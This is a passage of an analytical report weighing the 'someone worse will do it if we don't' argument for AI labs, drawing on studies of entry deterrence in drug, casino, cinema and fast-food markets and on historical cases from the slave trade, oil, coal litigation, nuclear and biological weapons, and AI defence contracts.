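A county may have only one cinema because its owner scared off a competitor, or because no competitor ever wanted to come. The two cases look the same in the data. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers can't observe a threat of entry that never materialises, so they can't easily separate successful deterrence from a lack of interest. Companies seldom disclose that they meant to deter competitors, because doing so may break antitrust law. AI founders are unusual in announcing this motive, but their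 announcements aren't evidence that a rival stayed out.

Ellison and Ellison (2011) found an indirect way to look for deterrence. The owner of a drug whose patent is about to expire may be able to do something costly that makes the market less attractive to makers of generic copies. This is worthwhile only for drugs with moderate sales, because nobody will copy a drug that sells very little, and somebody will copy one that sells very well whatever the owner does. In between, a small change in expected profit can change a competitor's decision.

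Their test therefore looks for unusual spending in medium-sized markets. Suppose a larger market and the prospect of competition both push a firm's spending in the same direction. A firm that ignored deterrence would then spend steadily more, or steadily less, as markets got bigger. If spending instead rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, the firm may be trying to deter entry. If the two influences push in opposite directions, either pattern could appear without any attempt to deter entry.

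In drug markets, a dip in advertising is the sign that a brand's owner is trying to deter generic rivals. Advertising a branded drug also helps its generic copies, because pharmacists often substitute them for the brand. An owner who wants to keep generics out should therefore advertise less and let the market shrink, which Ellison and Ellison call "playing dead".

Ellison and Ellison studied 63 drugs that lost patent or similar protection between 1986 and 1992. The table groups the drugs by sales and values a sales representative's time with doctors at $10 a minute, as they do.

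| Drugs by sales | Average yearly sales | Generic entry within three years | Visits to doctors, share of sales | Journal adverts, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $0.9m | 0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Second | $7.6m | 43% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Third | $22m | 86% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Fourth | $52m | 80% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Highest fifth | $127m | 92% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Owners advertised least in the second group, where generic entry was most uncertain. But the dip in visits was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.197). The journal figures are even weaker evidence, and economies of scale could explain them. In the year before expiry, only one of the nine drugs in the second group received more visits relative to its sales than before, though nine drugs are too few to establish a pattern.

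Owners can also deter generics by cutting prices or by selling a drug in more forms and doses, which makes the full range harder to copy. Ellison and Ellison found no convincing sign of either, and they describe the evidence overall as "not very strong". That evidence also concerns only whether owners tried to deter competitors. In the second group, 43 percent of drugs met a generic rival anyway, and nobody knows how many would have if their owners had advertised normally.

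### Where firms seem to deter rivals

Casinos provide more direct evidence, because developers' plans show who wanted to enter. *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (Cookson, 2017) found that US casinos added floor space when a developer planned to open nearby. They did so only when the newcomer's arrival was uncertain, as a firm trying to deter entry would. An average expansion of 2,300 square feet was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail.

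This is the best evidence here that sunk capacity, the device in Dixit's model, can keep an actual rival out. But the effect, 6.8 points, is modest. In the invented example in the first section, an entrant had to cut the worse actor's chance of building by about 22 points to break even, more than three times as much. Cookson concludes that deterrence is viable especially when newcomers face other significant barriers, so an expansion may stop a plan that was already in trouble but not a strong one.

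Gil and colleagues applied the idea of middling markets to drive-in cinemas, which spread across the United States after the Second World War. Equipment was getting cheaper and more films were becoming available, so an owner without competitors would have done better to wait. Opening early meant giving up those benefits, but it might convince a second owner that the county had no room for another cinema. As with the drugs, that could work only in a middling market.

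They measured a county's market size by its share of warm days, since bad weather closed drive-ins. Among the 1,996 counties that got a drive-in between 1945 and 1957, the chance of getting one before 1950 rose with the share of warm days until that share reached about 47 percent, then fell. The number of drive-ins at the end of the period kept rising with warmth, so the hottest counties weren't simply bad places for drive-ins. The result held under several definitions of early entry and of a warm day. It was less robust when they measured how many years each county waited for its first drive-in. On that measure, Ellison and Ellison's test found no significant reversal.

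They then estimated a model of the owners' decisions and compared it with a scenario where owners committed to their entry plans in advance, so nobody could gain by opening early to influence others. In mid-size markets, up to 50 percent more owners opened early because they wanted to preempt rivals. Preemption raised entry costs by about 5 percent and lowered the firms' expected value by about 1 percent, but it didn't change the long-run number of firms in the market.

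The motive to deter rivals therefore made firms enter earlier without reducing the number of firms. It might still have changed which firms entered. If a county has room for only one cinema, a careful owner who opens first keeps out a careless one, but the total is still one. Gil and colleagues treat all potential owners as identical, so their model can't show whether this happened. The model also assumes that owners could predict how profitable drive-ins would become, so it doesn't account for what they might have learned from the first ones to open.

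Igami and Yang (2016), in *Unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic games*, also found that Canadian hamburger chains entered neighbourhoods earlier in order to preempt rivals. They used old phone directories to trace five chains through 400 neighbourhoods in seven cities from 1970 to 2005, defining a neighbourhood as a cluster of restaurants within about half a mile of one another. Managers told them that three restaurants would saturate a typical neighbourhood, and there were three or fewer in more than 96 percent of the yearly observations.

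Before Igami and Yang allowed for lasting differences between neighbourhoods, the chains seemed slightly to prefer neighbourhoods with more competitors, although the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment, a competitor's presence clearly made a chain less likely to open. Good locations attract all the chains, so a simple comparison can make it look as if competitors attract each other.

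Igami and Yang then simulated a market in which rivals opened and closed restaurants regardless of what McDonald's did, so McDonald's couldn't influence them. In this simulation, McDonald's expanded much more slowly, reaching an average of one restaurant for every four neighbourhoods in 1992, more than ten years later than in the estimated model. The simulation measures how much the hope of deterring rivals sped up McDonald's expansion. It can't show how many rivals stayed away as a result, because it keeps the average number of rival restaurants the same by design.

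An established firm also has a reason to hold back, because its new outlets take customers from its old ones. When Igami and Yang weakened this effect in a second simulation, McDonald's reached an average of one restaurant for every two neighbourhoods five years sooner. Igami also found that established makers of hard disk drives were slow to innovate, despite strong reasons to preempt newcomers and a substantial cost advantage. Their reluctance to take sales from their own products explained at least 51 percent of the gap in timing between them and newcomers. An established firm therefore won't necessarily defend its niche by moving first.

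The airline evidence is harder to classify. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) examines routes that Southwest Airlines suddenly became more likely to enter as its network grew. Other airlines cut their fares on those routes, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it began flying them. The other airlines didn't cut fares on routes from competing airports that Southwest didn't use, so a general fall in prices is an unlikely explanation.

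Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence on whether the airlines cut fares to keep Southwest out or to prepare for sharing the route with it, for example by winning passengers' loyalty before it arrived. Either way, a credible threat of entry influenced rivals without displacing any of them, so a careful organisation might affect an industry just by being ready to enter it. The airlines responded by competing harder, which is good for passengers, but AI labs that did the same might release their models sooner and test them less.

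### Where a rival's presence attracts others

Toivanen and Waterson (2005), in *Market Structure and Entry*, found the opposite in Britain. From 1991 to 1995, McDonald's and Burger King were each more likely to open in a district where the other already had a restaurant. The yearly rates in Toivanen and Waterson's 2001 working paper show this pattern before any statistical adjustment.

| Restaurants already in the district | McDonald's opened | Burger King opened |
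|---|---|---|
| One Burger King, no McDonald's | 21% | about 7% |
| One McDonald's, no Burger King | 7.2% | 12.8% |

Both chains were less likely to open in districts that had neither. District size could explain some of this difference, since some of the empty districts were probably too small for any hamburger restaurant. The smallest district with a McDonald's had 41,300 people. But the difference remained when Toivanen and Waterson adjusted for population and other local conditions.

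They think a competitor's presence encourages entry because chains learn from it. A chain doesn't know how many customers a district has, but it can watch how a competitor's restaurant does there. The news may be good or bad, but it can still encourage entry on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a district is equally likely to have 60,000 or 140,000 potential customers. A chain that knows only the average has a 5 percent chance of opening there in a given year. The chance would be 1 percent if it knew the district was small and 15 percent if it knew the district was large. If watching a competitor reveals the size, the average chance rises to 8 percent, because good news adds 10 points and bad news removes only 4.

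Competition works against this because the newcomer has to share the customers. If the two firms sold identical products and fought hard enough on price, no amount of learning would make the district attractive. Toivanen and Waterson found that existing rival restaurants reduced the profit a chain could expect from each customer but raised its estimate of how many customers there were by enough to outweigh the loss.

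Igami and Yang suspect that such findings arise because good locations attract every chain. They say, inaccurately, that the British study doesn't allow for unobserved differences between markets. Toivanen and Waterson used several methods to allow for these differences and found that they generally mattered little, though the methods may have missed something. The two studies also define a market differently. Some British districts had over a million people and covered hundreds of square miles, so a McDonald's in one town could be evidence of demand for a Burger King miles away without taking its customers. A chain could therefore be deterred by a rival within half a mile and still be drawn to a district where that rival operates.

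Other work on the same industries suggests that one chain's entry can attract another. *Burger King and McDonald's* (Yang, 2012) estimated that each additional McDonald's in a British market raised Burger King's chance of opening a restaurant there by about 18 percentage points. It was less clear whether Burger King had any such effect on McDonald's, so the smaller chain may have been following the larger one. *March of the Chains* (Yang, 2012) used the Canadian data from 1970 to 2005 and found that chains herded into markets where others had done well and avoided those where others had failed. An early entrant that visibly fails can therefore deter later ones.

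In China, KFC and McDonald's had to introduce customers to an unfamiliar kind of food. Shen and Xiao (2013), in *McDonald's and KFC in China*, traced both chains from 1987 to 2007 and found that each was more likely to add restaurants in a city where the other was larger. Shen and Xiao consider learning by customers as well as the learning by firms that Toivanen and Waterson describe. People who try a hamburger at one chain may become customers of the other, so the first chain enlarges the market for both. *Competitors and Companions* (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2017) adds that the Chinese fast-food industry was huge and growing rapidly, which left room for two large chains.

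Hashmi, Xiao and Shen, in *Entry- and Sunk-Cost Spillovers from the Rival*, infer from the decisions of KFC and McDonald's how each chain affected the other's costs. In cities the rival hadn't reached, having the rival's nearest city 100 kilometres closer lowered the cost of entry by 1.22 standard deviations for KFC and 1.52 for McDonald's. Once the rival was in the city, each extra rival restaurant made entry cheaper for McDonald's but more expensive for KFC. The effect on the cost of adding further restaurants was much smaller. A pioneer in this market mainly helped its rival enter new places, and that kind of induced entry should worry a founder most.

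### When a new kind of organisation becomes normal

Economists usually follow a few firms for years or decades. Sociologists in organisational ecology have counted whole populations of organisations, often from the first one founded. In their 1992 book *Dynamics of Organizational Populations*, Michael Hannan and Glenn Carroll argue that the rate at which people found new organisations depends on how many of the same kind already exist, which they call density dependence.

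The first few organisations of a new kind struggle to find lenders, recruits and customers, because people don't yet understand what they are. Each additional one makes the kind more familiar, until people take it for granted. This is legitimation, and it encourages further foundings. But more organisations also compete for the same money, staff and customers, and eventually the crowding outweighs the familiarity. A common way to write the theory is

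**Founding rate = c · N^α · e^(−βN²)**

Here N is the number of existing organisations, α (between 0 and 1) is the strength of legitimation, β is the strength of competition, and c covers all other conditions. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.0001 for β, the rate changes as follows.

| Existing organisations | Founding rate, compared with one organisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
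| 50 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 1.3 |

In this example, the second organisation raises the founding rate by 41 percent, while the twenty-first raises it by only 2 percent. After the fiftieth, each new organisation lowers it. Hannan and Carroll found that founding rates rose and then fell in this way in populations as different as American labour unions, breweries and life insurance companies, and Manhattan banks.

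In a 1995 study of car makers in five European countries, Hannan, Carroll and two colleagues found that legitimation crossed borders more easily than competition did. News of French car making could encourage a founder in Italy, but French factories competed less than Italian ones for that founder's workers and customers. If AI is similar, a lab could make the business look normal in countries where it doesn't compete.

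Critics accept that foundings often rise and then fall but dispute the reason. Lynne Zucker objected in 1989 that the theory's supporters inferred legitimacy from the number of organisations without measuring it. Rising demand, falling costs or learning of the kind Toivanen and Waterson describe could also make foundings rise while numbers are low. Carroll and Hannan replied that growing numbers cause legitimacy and are not just a substitute measure of it, and that a pattern found in so many populations needs a general explanation.

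Later work gave the critics some support. Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput showed by simulation in 1991 that hidden differences between organisations could make legitimation appear to affect failure rates even when it had no effect. Igami and Yang found a similar problem with good and bad neighbourhoods, but for openings rather than closures. In a 1992 study of childcare centres in Toronto, Joel Baum and Christine Oliver found that the encouraging effect of the number of centres disappeared once they accounted for the centres' formal ties to government and community institutions.

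The Toronto result suggests that who accepts an organisation may matter more than how many similar organisations exist. One AI lab with government contracts and well-known scientists might do more to make the field respectable than several obscure labs. Founders with good reputations would therefore run a greater risk of legitimising the field, and they are also the most likely to say they would be safer than their rivals.

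### What separates the two sets of cases

The studies fit together better than their headlines suggest, because the markets differ in what firms knew and how much room there was.

| Market | Knowledge of demand | Room for rivals | Cost of leaving | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs losing protection | good: sales were on record | depended on sales | not studied | weak signs that owners tried to deter |
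| US casinos | reasonable: an established business | limited by other barriers | high: buildings are hard to reuse | some planned rivals stayed out |
| US drive-ins | growing with the industry | a few per county | high: sites earned little from other uses | earlier entry, same number in the end |
| Canadian neighbourhoods | improved over 35 years | about three restaurants | high: opening costs were sunk | competition, and earlier entry by McDonald's |
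| British districts | uncertain for a fairly new product | often plenty | high: closures were rare | rivals attracted |
| Chinese cities | poor at first | plenty, and growing | not compared here | rivals attracted |

The cost of leaving doesn't explain the difference. McDonald's had closed fewer than 1 percent of the restaurants it had ever opened in Britain, so Burger King had good reason to expect it to stay, but opened nearby anyway. In Judd's model, a firm that can leave easily can't deter a rival, and the British case shows that a firm likely to stay doesn't deter one either if the market is large enough for both.

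Whether rivals already know that demand exists better explains why early entry deters some and attracts others. Casino developers already know that Americans gamble, so a competitor's expansion mostly makes the market look crowded. The first hamburger restaurant in a Chinese city showed rivals that people there would buy hamburgers, and it introduced those people to the product. The Canadian studies suggest that both effects can occur in one industry, since they found evidence of preemption and of herding among the same chains in the same years.

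A market's room for more firms matters too, but researchers often infer it from how many firms eventually entered, which makes the explanation partly circular. It is also hard to judge in advance, because a founder who sees one other organisation in a niche can't tell whether the niche is nearly full or just beginning to grow.

### How much carries over to AI

A founder couldn't use any of these estimates for AI, because they come from comparing hundreds or thousands of similar local markets, and frontier AI is close to a single world market with one history. Ellison and Ellison's test can't work there because it requires comparing small, medium and large markets. The studies also treat local markets as separate, so a chain that McDonald's keeps out of one neighbourhood can open in the next without counting as a failure of deterrence. But an AI developer whom one lab keeps from starting a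 company may join another lab and bring the same skills and investors.

The firms in these studies also differ little in how much harm they do, so counting them is usually enough, but the preemption argument depends on which firm stays out. Cookson's result comes closest to measuring p0 − p1, the fall in a rival's chance of entering, but a planned casino that fails to open may be the weakest rather than the worst-run.

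The conditions for deterrence carry over, and they look unfavourable for frontier labs. Rivals copied at least 80 percent of the drugs in each of the three best-selling groups, and the owners could do little to stop them. A market in which investors expect enormous profits is more like the market for those drugs than the market for drugs with middling sales. Some rivals also have motives other than profit, which would make them harder to deter than a casino developer.

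The market for evaluation may resemble a mid-sized market, where an early entrant can deter rivals, or a Chinese city with no fast-food chain, where it can attract them. If labs have little money for outside testing, one capable tester could leave no room for another. If labs don't yet know what testing is worth, the first tester may show them its value and so create business for others. That is welcome if the newcomers are competent, but if labs can choose the most lenient tester, a possibility discussed in the later comparison of certifiers, the first tester may have created a market for lax competitors.

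Preemption and attraction also both depend on timing, and both are probably strongest for the first entrant. A founder has the best chance of taking a scarce place by arriving before anybody else. Outsiders also know least then about whether the business will work, so they learn the most from the founder's success. Once a field has several well-funded companies, another entrant gives investors little new information. It probably attracts fewer new rivals than the first company did, but there are also fewer places left for it to take.

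## What happened when a supplier withdrew or a feared rival was misjudged

Market data mostly record firms that entered. Cases where suppliers stopped, or where rivals' secret programmes later became known, can help show whether someone else would have done the same work.

### Britain leaves the slave trade

In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more captives out of Africa than those of any other nation. Defenders of the slave trade said that foreigners would take it over if Britain gave it up. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Admiral Sir Charles Pole warned the House of Commons in March 1807 that the trade "would be immediately taken up by the enemy", who would use it to strengthen its own navy. Pole wanted to delay the ban until 1812, and lost by 175 votes to 17.

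Lord Grenville, the prime minister, had answered the same argument in the House of Lords that February. He said a man might as well justify a robbery on the grounds that he knew bandits were ready to commit it. He also disputed the argument's factual basis, saying that the United States was about to ban its own trade, the war stopped France and Spain from carrying on theirs, and Portugal had no capital to expand.

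William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, made similar points in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807), though he conceded that what France, Spain and Portugal would do later was "mere speculation". He added that as long as Britain went on trading, every other country could make the same argument and cite Britain as its reason not to stop. He also thought the likely replacements were less bad, because he believed the Spanish and Portuguese colonies treated slaves far better than the British ones did. The death rates on Cuban and Brazilian sugar estates make that hard to accept.

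Eltis (2001), in *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, estimated how many captives each nation's ships took from Africa.

| Period | British | Portuguese | Spanish | French | All nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 741,300 | 626,200 | 8,600 | 419,500 | 1,921,100 |
| 1801–1825 | 257,000 | 871,600 | 204,800 | 217,900 | 1,645,100 |
| 1826–1850 | 0 | 1,247,700 | 279,200 | 94,100 | 1,621,000 |
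| 1851–1867 | 0 | 154,200 | 23,400 | 3,200 | 180,700 |

The Portugal column includes Brazilian ships. The second row includes several years of legal British trading before the ban. The totals are probably somewhat low, since the SlaveVoyages database now implies about 12.5 million captives for the whole trade, compared with 11.1 million in Eltis's estimates.

Grenville was wrong about Portugal and Spain. Portuguese ships carried about 25,000 enslaved people a year in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, and by Eltis's figures about 43,000 a year from 1811 to 1855. Pole was right that others would take up the trade but wrong to fear it would be France, whose trade roughly halved and then halved again.

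Comparing 1776–1800 with 1826–1850 gives a crude replacement rate. The British, French, Dutch, American and Danish slave trades together shrank by about 1.19 million captives, while the Portuguese and Spanish trades grew by about 890,000, or 75 percent of that loss. The total number of captives fell by 16 percent.

The 75 percent does not measure the effect of British abolition. Brazil was buying more captives to grow coffee and sugar, and Portuguese ships had long supplied it, so much of the growth in the Portuguese trade would probably have happened anyway. On the other side, Britain closed its own colonies to new captives as well as withdrawing its ships, so no foreign carrier could legally take over the supply of Jamaica. Wilberforce had expected this closure by itself to remove a large part of the evil. Cuba is the clearest example of replacement. Foreign ships, including British ones,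 had brought most of its captives, and when the British and Americans left, Spanish merchants learned to run the voyages themselves.

Britain then spent decades trying to stop the slave trade it had left. In 1814 Wilberforce lobbied for the peace settlement to make France abolish its trade at once, but France agreed only to abolish it in five years, according to the Open University. British warships patrolled the West African coast until after the American Civil War, according to HistoryNet. The trade collapsed after 1850, when Brazil, under pressure from the British navy, began to enforce its own ban. The number of enslaved people shipped from Africa fell from about 65,000 a year in the second quarter of the century to under 11,000.

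Most of the slave trade continued for more than forty years after Britain withdrew. Yet Britain could hardly have campaigned against other nations' slave ships while it remained one of the largest carriers. The example is more encouraging for a country that gives something up and then presses others to follow than for a company, which has no navy to apply that pressure.

### How much oil other producers replace

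Economists have a simple way to estimate replacement in a market with one world price. When a producer withholds oil, the price rises, which leads other producers to pump more and buyers to use less. Let s be the percentage by which the other producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and d the percentage by which buyers cut consumption. If the producer that withdraws is small compared with the market, then

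**Replacement rate = s / (s + d)**

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day and one producer withholds 1 million. If the elasticity of supply (s) is 0.6 and the elasticity of demand (d) is 0.3, the price rises by about 1.1 percent. Other producers add about 670,000 barrels a day, a replacement rate of 67 percent, and buyers use about 330,000 fewer. The rate reaches 100 percent only if buyers don't respond to the price at all, or if other producers can expand without limit at the old price.

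Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus applied this reasoning to a proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands in *Impact of the Keystone XL Pipeline on Global Oil Markets and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2014). They estimated that each extra barrel the pipeline made possible would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. By the same estimate, if a barrel were left in the ground, other producers would replace about 40 percent of it. Erickson later gave evidence in a case against Shell, citing research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences. According to the Hague Court of Appeal (2024), the research indicated that world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit of American production lost, meaning other producers would replace 40 to 80 percent of it.

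In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (2017), Taran Fæhn and colleagues asked what mix of burning less fossil fuel and producing less would let Norway lower global emissions at the least cost to itself. They found that about two-thirds of the reduction should come from producing less. That share would have been zero if other countries replaced every barrel Norway stopped producing.

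These figures all come from models and depend on elasticities that economists dispute. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, could also change its own output in response. Still, it is extreme to assume that other producers would replace all the withdrawn oil, even though oil is about as interchangeable as a product can be.

If rivals replace only part of the supply a producer withdraws, the preemption argument requires the replacement to be worse by enough to outweigh the reduction in supply. Withdrawing increases total harm only when R × w is greater than 1, where R is the fraction of the withdrawn supply that is replaced and w is the harm from one replacement unit divided by the harm from one withdrawn unit.

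| Replacement rate | How harmful replacements must be before withdrawing backfires |
|---|---|
| 40% | more than 2.5 times as harmful |
| 67% | more than 1.5 times |
| 80% | more than 1.25 times |
| 95% | more than 1.05 times |

A producer that pumps oil slightly more cleanly than its competitors therefore can't use this argument to justify pumping it unless they would replace almost all of the oil it withheld. The calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to output, which is roughly true of carbon dioxide but may not be true of AI.

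### The "market substitution" defence in court

Mining and oil companies have had to defend in court, against opposing experts, the claim that someone else will do it if they don't. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) decided an appeal by Gloucester Resources, which wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The mine would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years and caused at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the coal.

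The company's expert said that if Australia didn't supply this steelmaking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The expert added that those mines might be worse, because Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world. This is the whole preemption argument, including the claim about the worse actor, and earlier Australian courts had accepted versions of it.

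The chief judge, Brian Preston, rejected both parts. The company had no evidence about prices or competing supplies to show that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill. India was taxing coal, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead by refusing mines of their own. Preston added that, as a matter of principle, an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might have the same impact.

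On the claim that foreign replacements would be dirtier, Preston relied on two coal experts who disagreed about demand but agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet it. That answers the claim that a worse mine would replace Rocky Hill, but it also suggests that an equally good one might, in which case refusing Rocky Hill would have prevented less than the full 37.8 million tonnes of emissions. Preston didn't need an exact figure, because he found that the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were reason enough to refuse it.

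The Shell case had the opposite outcome. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024, mainly because it found no scientific agreement on the percentage an individual company should cut. The court also considered whether the order would have done any good.

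About two-thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reports come from oil and gas that others produce and Shell resells. Shell could have obeyed the order by reselling less, but the producers would have kept pumping and another trader would have delivered the fuel. Shell's expert noted that the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, disturbed the spot market for oil for only a few months. The environmental group Milieudefensie, which had brought the case, replied that Shell owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals that no rival could replace overnight. The judges answered that Shell could sell less fuel and still rent out its tankers, refineries and terminals.

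The judges also set aside the 0.2 to 0.6 range because it concerned a whole country's production, not one company's sales. They wrote that other firms can make up for a limit on production less easily than for a limit on sales. Milieudefensie had also argued that the order would make other investors more cautious, but the judges called this too speculative.

The two courts disagreed less about economics than these results suggest. In New South Wales, the company had to prove that others would replace its coal, while in The Hague, the campaigners had to prove that others wouldn't replace Shell's sales. Both failed. When nobody knows the replacement rate, the outcome depends on who has to prove it. AI founders usually ask critics to show that staying out would have worked, but the founders' argument doesn't justify putting the burden of proof on critics.

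Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*, one question now before the court is how to assess effectiveness and causality. The court heard the case in May 2026. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, still maintains that a ruling against the company would not reduce customers' demand for fuel (Insurance Journal, 2026).

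### The German bomb

With weapons, the rival usually works in secret, so the argument depends on intelligence and guesswork. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 had good reasons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

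By the summer of 1942, when the Manhattan Project was getting under way, the German authorities had decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war. They kept the research going on a small scale, and it never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans didn't know this until November 1944, when Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission they had sent into Europe behind the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

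At about the same time, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told Joseph Rotblat that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat left Los Alamos before the end of the year, but nearly everyone else stayed. In 1985 he recalled that some colleagues had wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some had thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some had feared for their careers.

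Fear of a German bomb was a fair reason to start the Manhattan Project, but the fear was mistaken for more than two years before anyone in charge could be sure. By then the project had factories, more than a hundred thousand staff and another enemy to use the bomb on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped the first bomb on Japan in August. An organisation founded to forestall a particular rival may likewise continue after the reason for it has gone. Its founder could guard against this by writing down at the start what evidence about the rival would be enough to stop.

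The Germans also misjudged the race. The British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. On the evening of the Hiroshima bombing, several of them, who had assumed they were ahead, at first refused to believe the news.

Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, because one physicist among hundreds was almost completely replaceable. He was less replaceable in his later work, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences on arms control, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His case can't show what would have happened if the United States hadn't tried to build the bomb.

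The Manhattan Project helped a rival, the Soviet Union, build its own bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies at Los Alamos supplied details of the design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union would very probably have built a bomb eventually, but it learned from the Manhattan Project that one was possible and roughly how to make it, and Hiroshima made building one urgent. This history is awkward for anyone who takes the project as a model for AI, as Sam Altman did in 2015.

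### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, and the army later destroyed its stocks. The United States gave up little, because germ weapons were hard to control on a battlefield and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had pressed for the decision, argued that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a risk this report calls induced entry.

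The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 it began to set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug and vaccine makers. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

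Here the rival was much worse than most people thought, and anyone who argued in 1969 that the Soviets would carry on regardless would have been right. It doesn't follow that the United States should have carried on too, because the argument also depends on one's own participation changing what the rival does, and it probably didn't. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s and had survived a quarter of a century of American competition, so there is little reason to think that more competition would have ended it.

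American restraint may even have encouraged the Soviet weapons programme, though through deception rather than weakness. Many Soviet officials never believed that the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who studied the episode, argued that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to support the work. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded the leadership that the new genetics would make better weapons possible, and the funding also paid for research they wanted to do. Historians can't cleanly separate these causes.

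Rival governments overestimated the weak German weapons programme because they feared it, and underestimated the strong Soviet one because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty. Since the errors ran in opposite directions, a founder can't correct for them by always discounting the threat or always assuming the worst. Inspections would have helped in both cases. Without them, neither an abstaining country nor its rival learns whether the other is really abstaining.

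### Google and Project Maven

AI companies have refused military work, which tests whether another supplier will replace them. The US defence department started Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and objects in drone footage automatically. Google supplied software under a contract initially worth about $9 million. In the spring of 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following March. It also published principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

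The work went on. Palantir, a data-analysis company with roots in intelligence work, took over a central part of it, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied other parts. Palantir's leaders had criticised Google for leaving, and they made no comparable promise about weapons. In 2024 a US Central Command official said that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million to supply it more widely. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each received a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

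Google's replacement took over almost all of the software work and was more willing than Google to see the software used in combat. Defenders of the preemption argument can fairly cite this case, but they would also have to show that Google would have kept the software away from targeting if it had stayed. Nothing suggests that the department would have let a supplier decide that. It is also unknown how much time Maven lost. Google's exit may have delayed the later software or made it worse, and a study of who won the contracts couldn't detect that.

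### Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the same department in early 2026 differed because Anthropic wanted to keep the work. It had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the department's classified networks, partly through Palantir. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

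After Amodei refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Anthropic went to court over it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns and that the department had agreed to put them in the contract. But the terms OpenAI published were looser. They allowed all lawful purposes and barred the system from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on and involve staff with security clearances. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy",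 and OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. xAI had by then accepted the department's any-lawful-use standard for classified work.

The main difference is who can change the limits. The department can loosen a contract that forbids whatever current policy forbids, because it writes the policy. Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same. On paper, then, the replacement came on weaker terms, as one would expect from the preemption argument. Outsiders can't tell whether the department has since used OpenAI's models for anything that Anthropic would have refused.

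The episode is also a problem for the argument. Anthropic had entered early and held the niche, but lost it as soon as it tried to enforce the limits that made it the more careful supplier. The models of entry deterrence discussed earlier assume that the first firm can stay if it wants to, but when there is one powerful buyer and several able sellers, it can stay only on the buyer's terms. Still, Anthropic was able to refuse those terms because it was already a supplier, and its refusal made them a public issue, which probably helped to tighten OpenAI's wording on surveillance. A company that had never sold to the department would have found it harder to start that public debate.

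The department found another seller in an evening, but it gave itself six months to phase Claude out because its staff and contractors had built the model into their systems.

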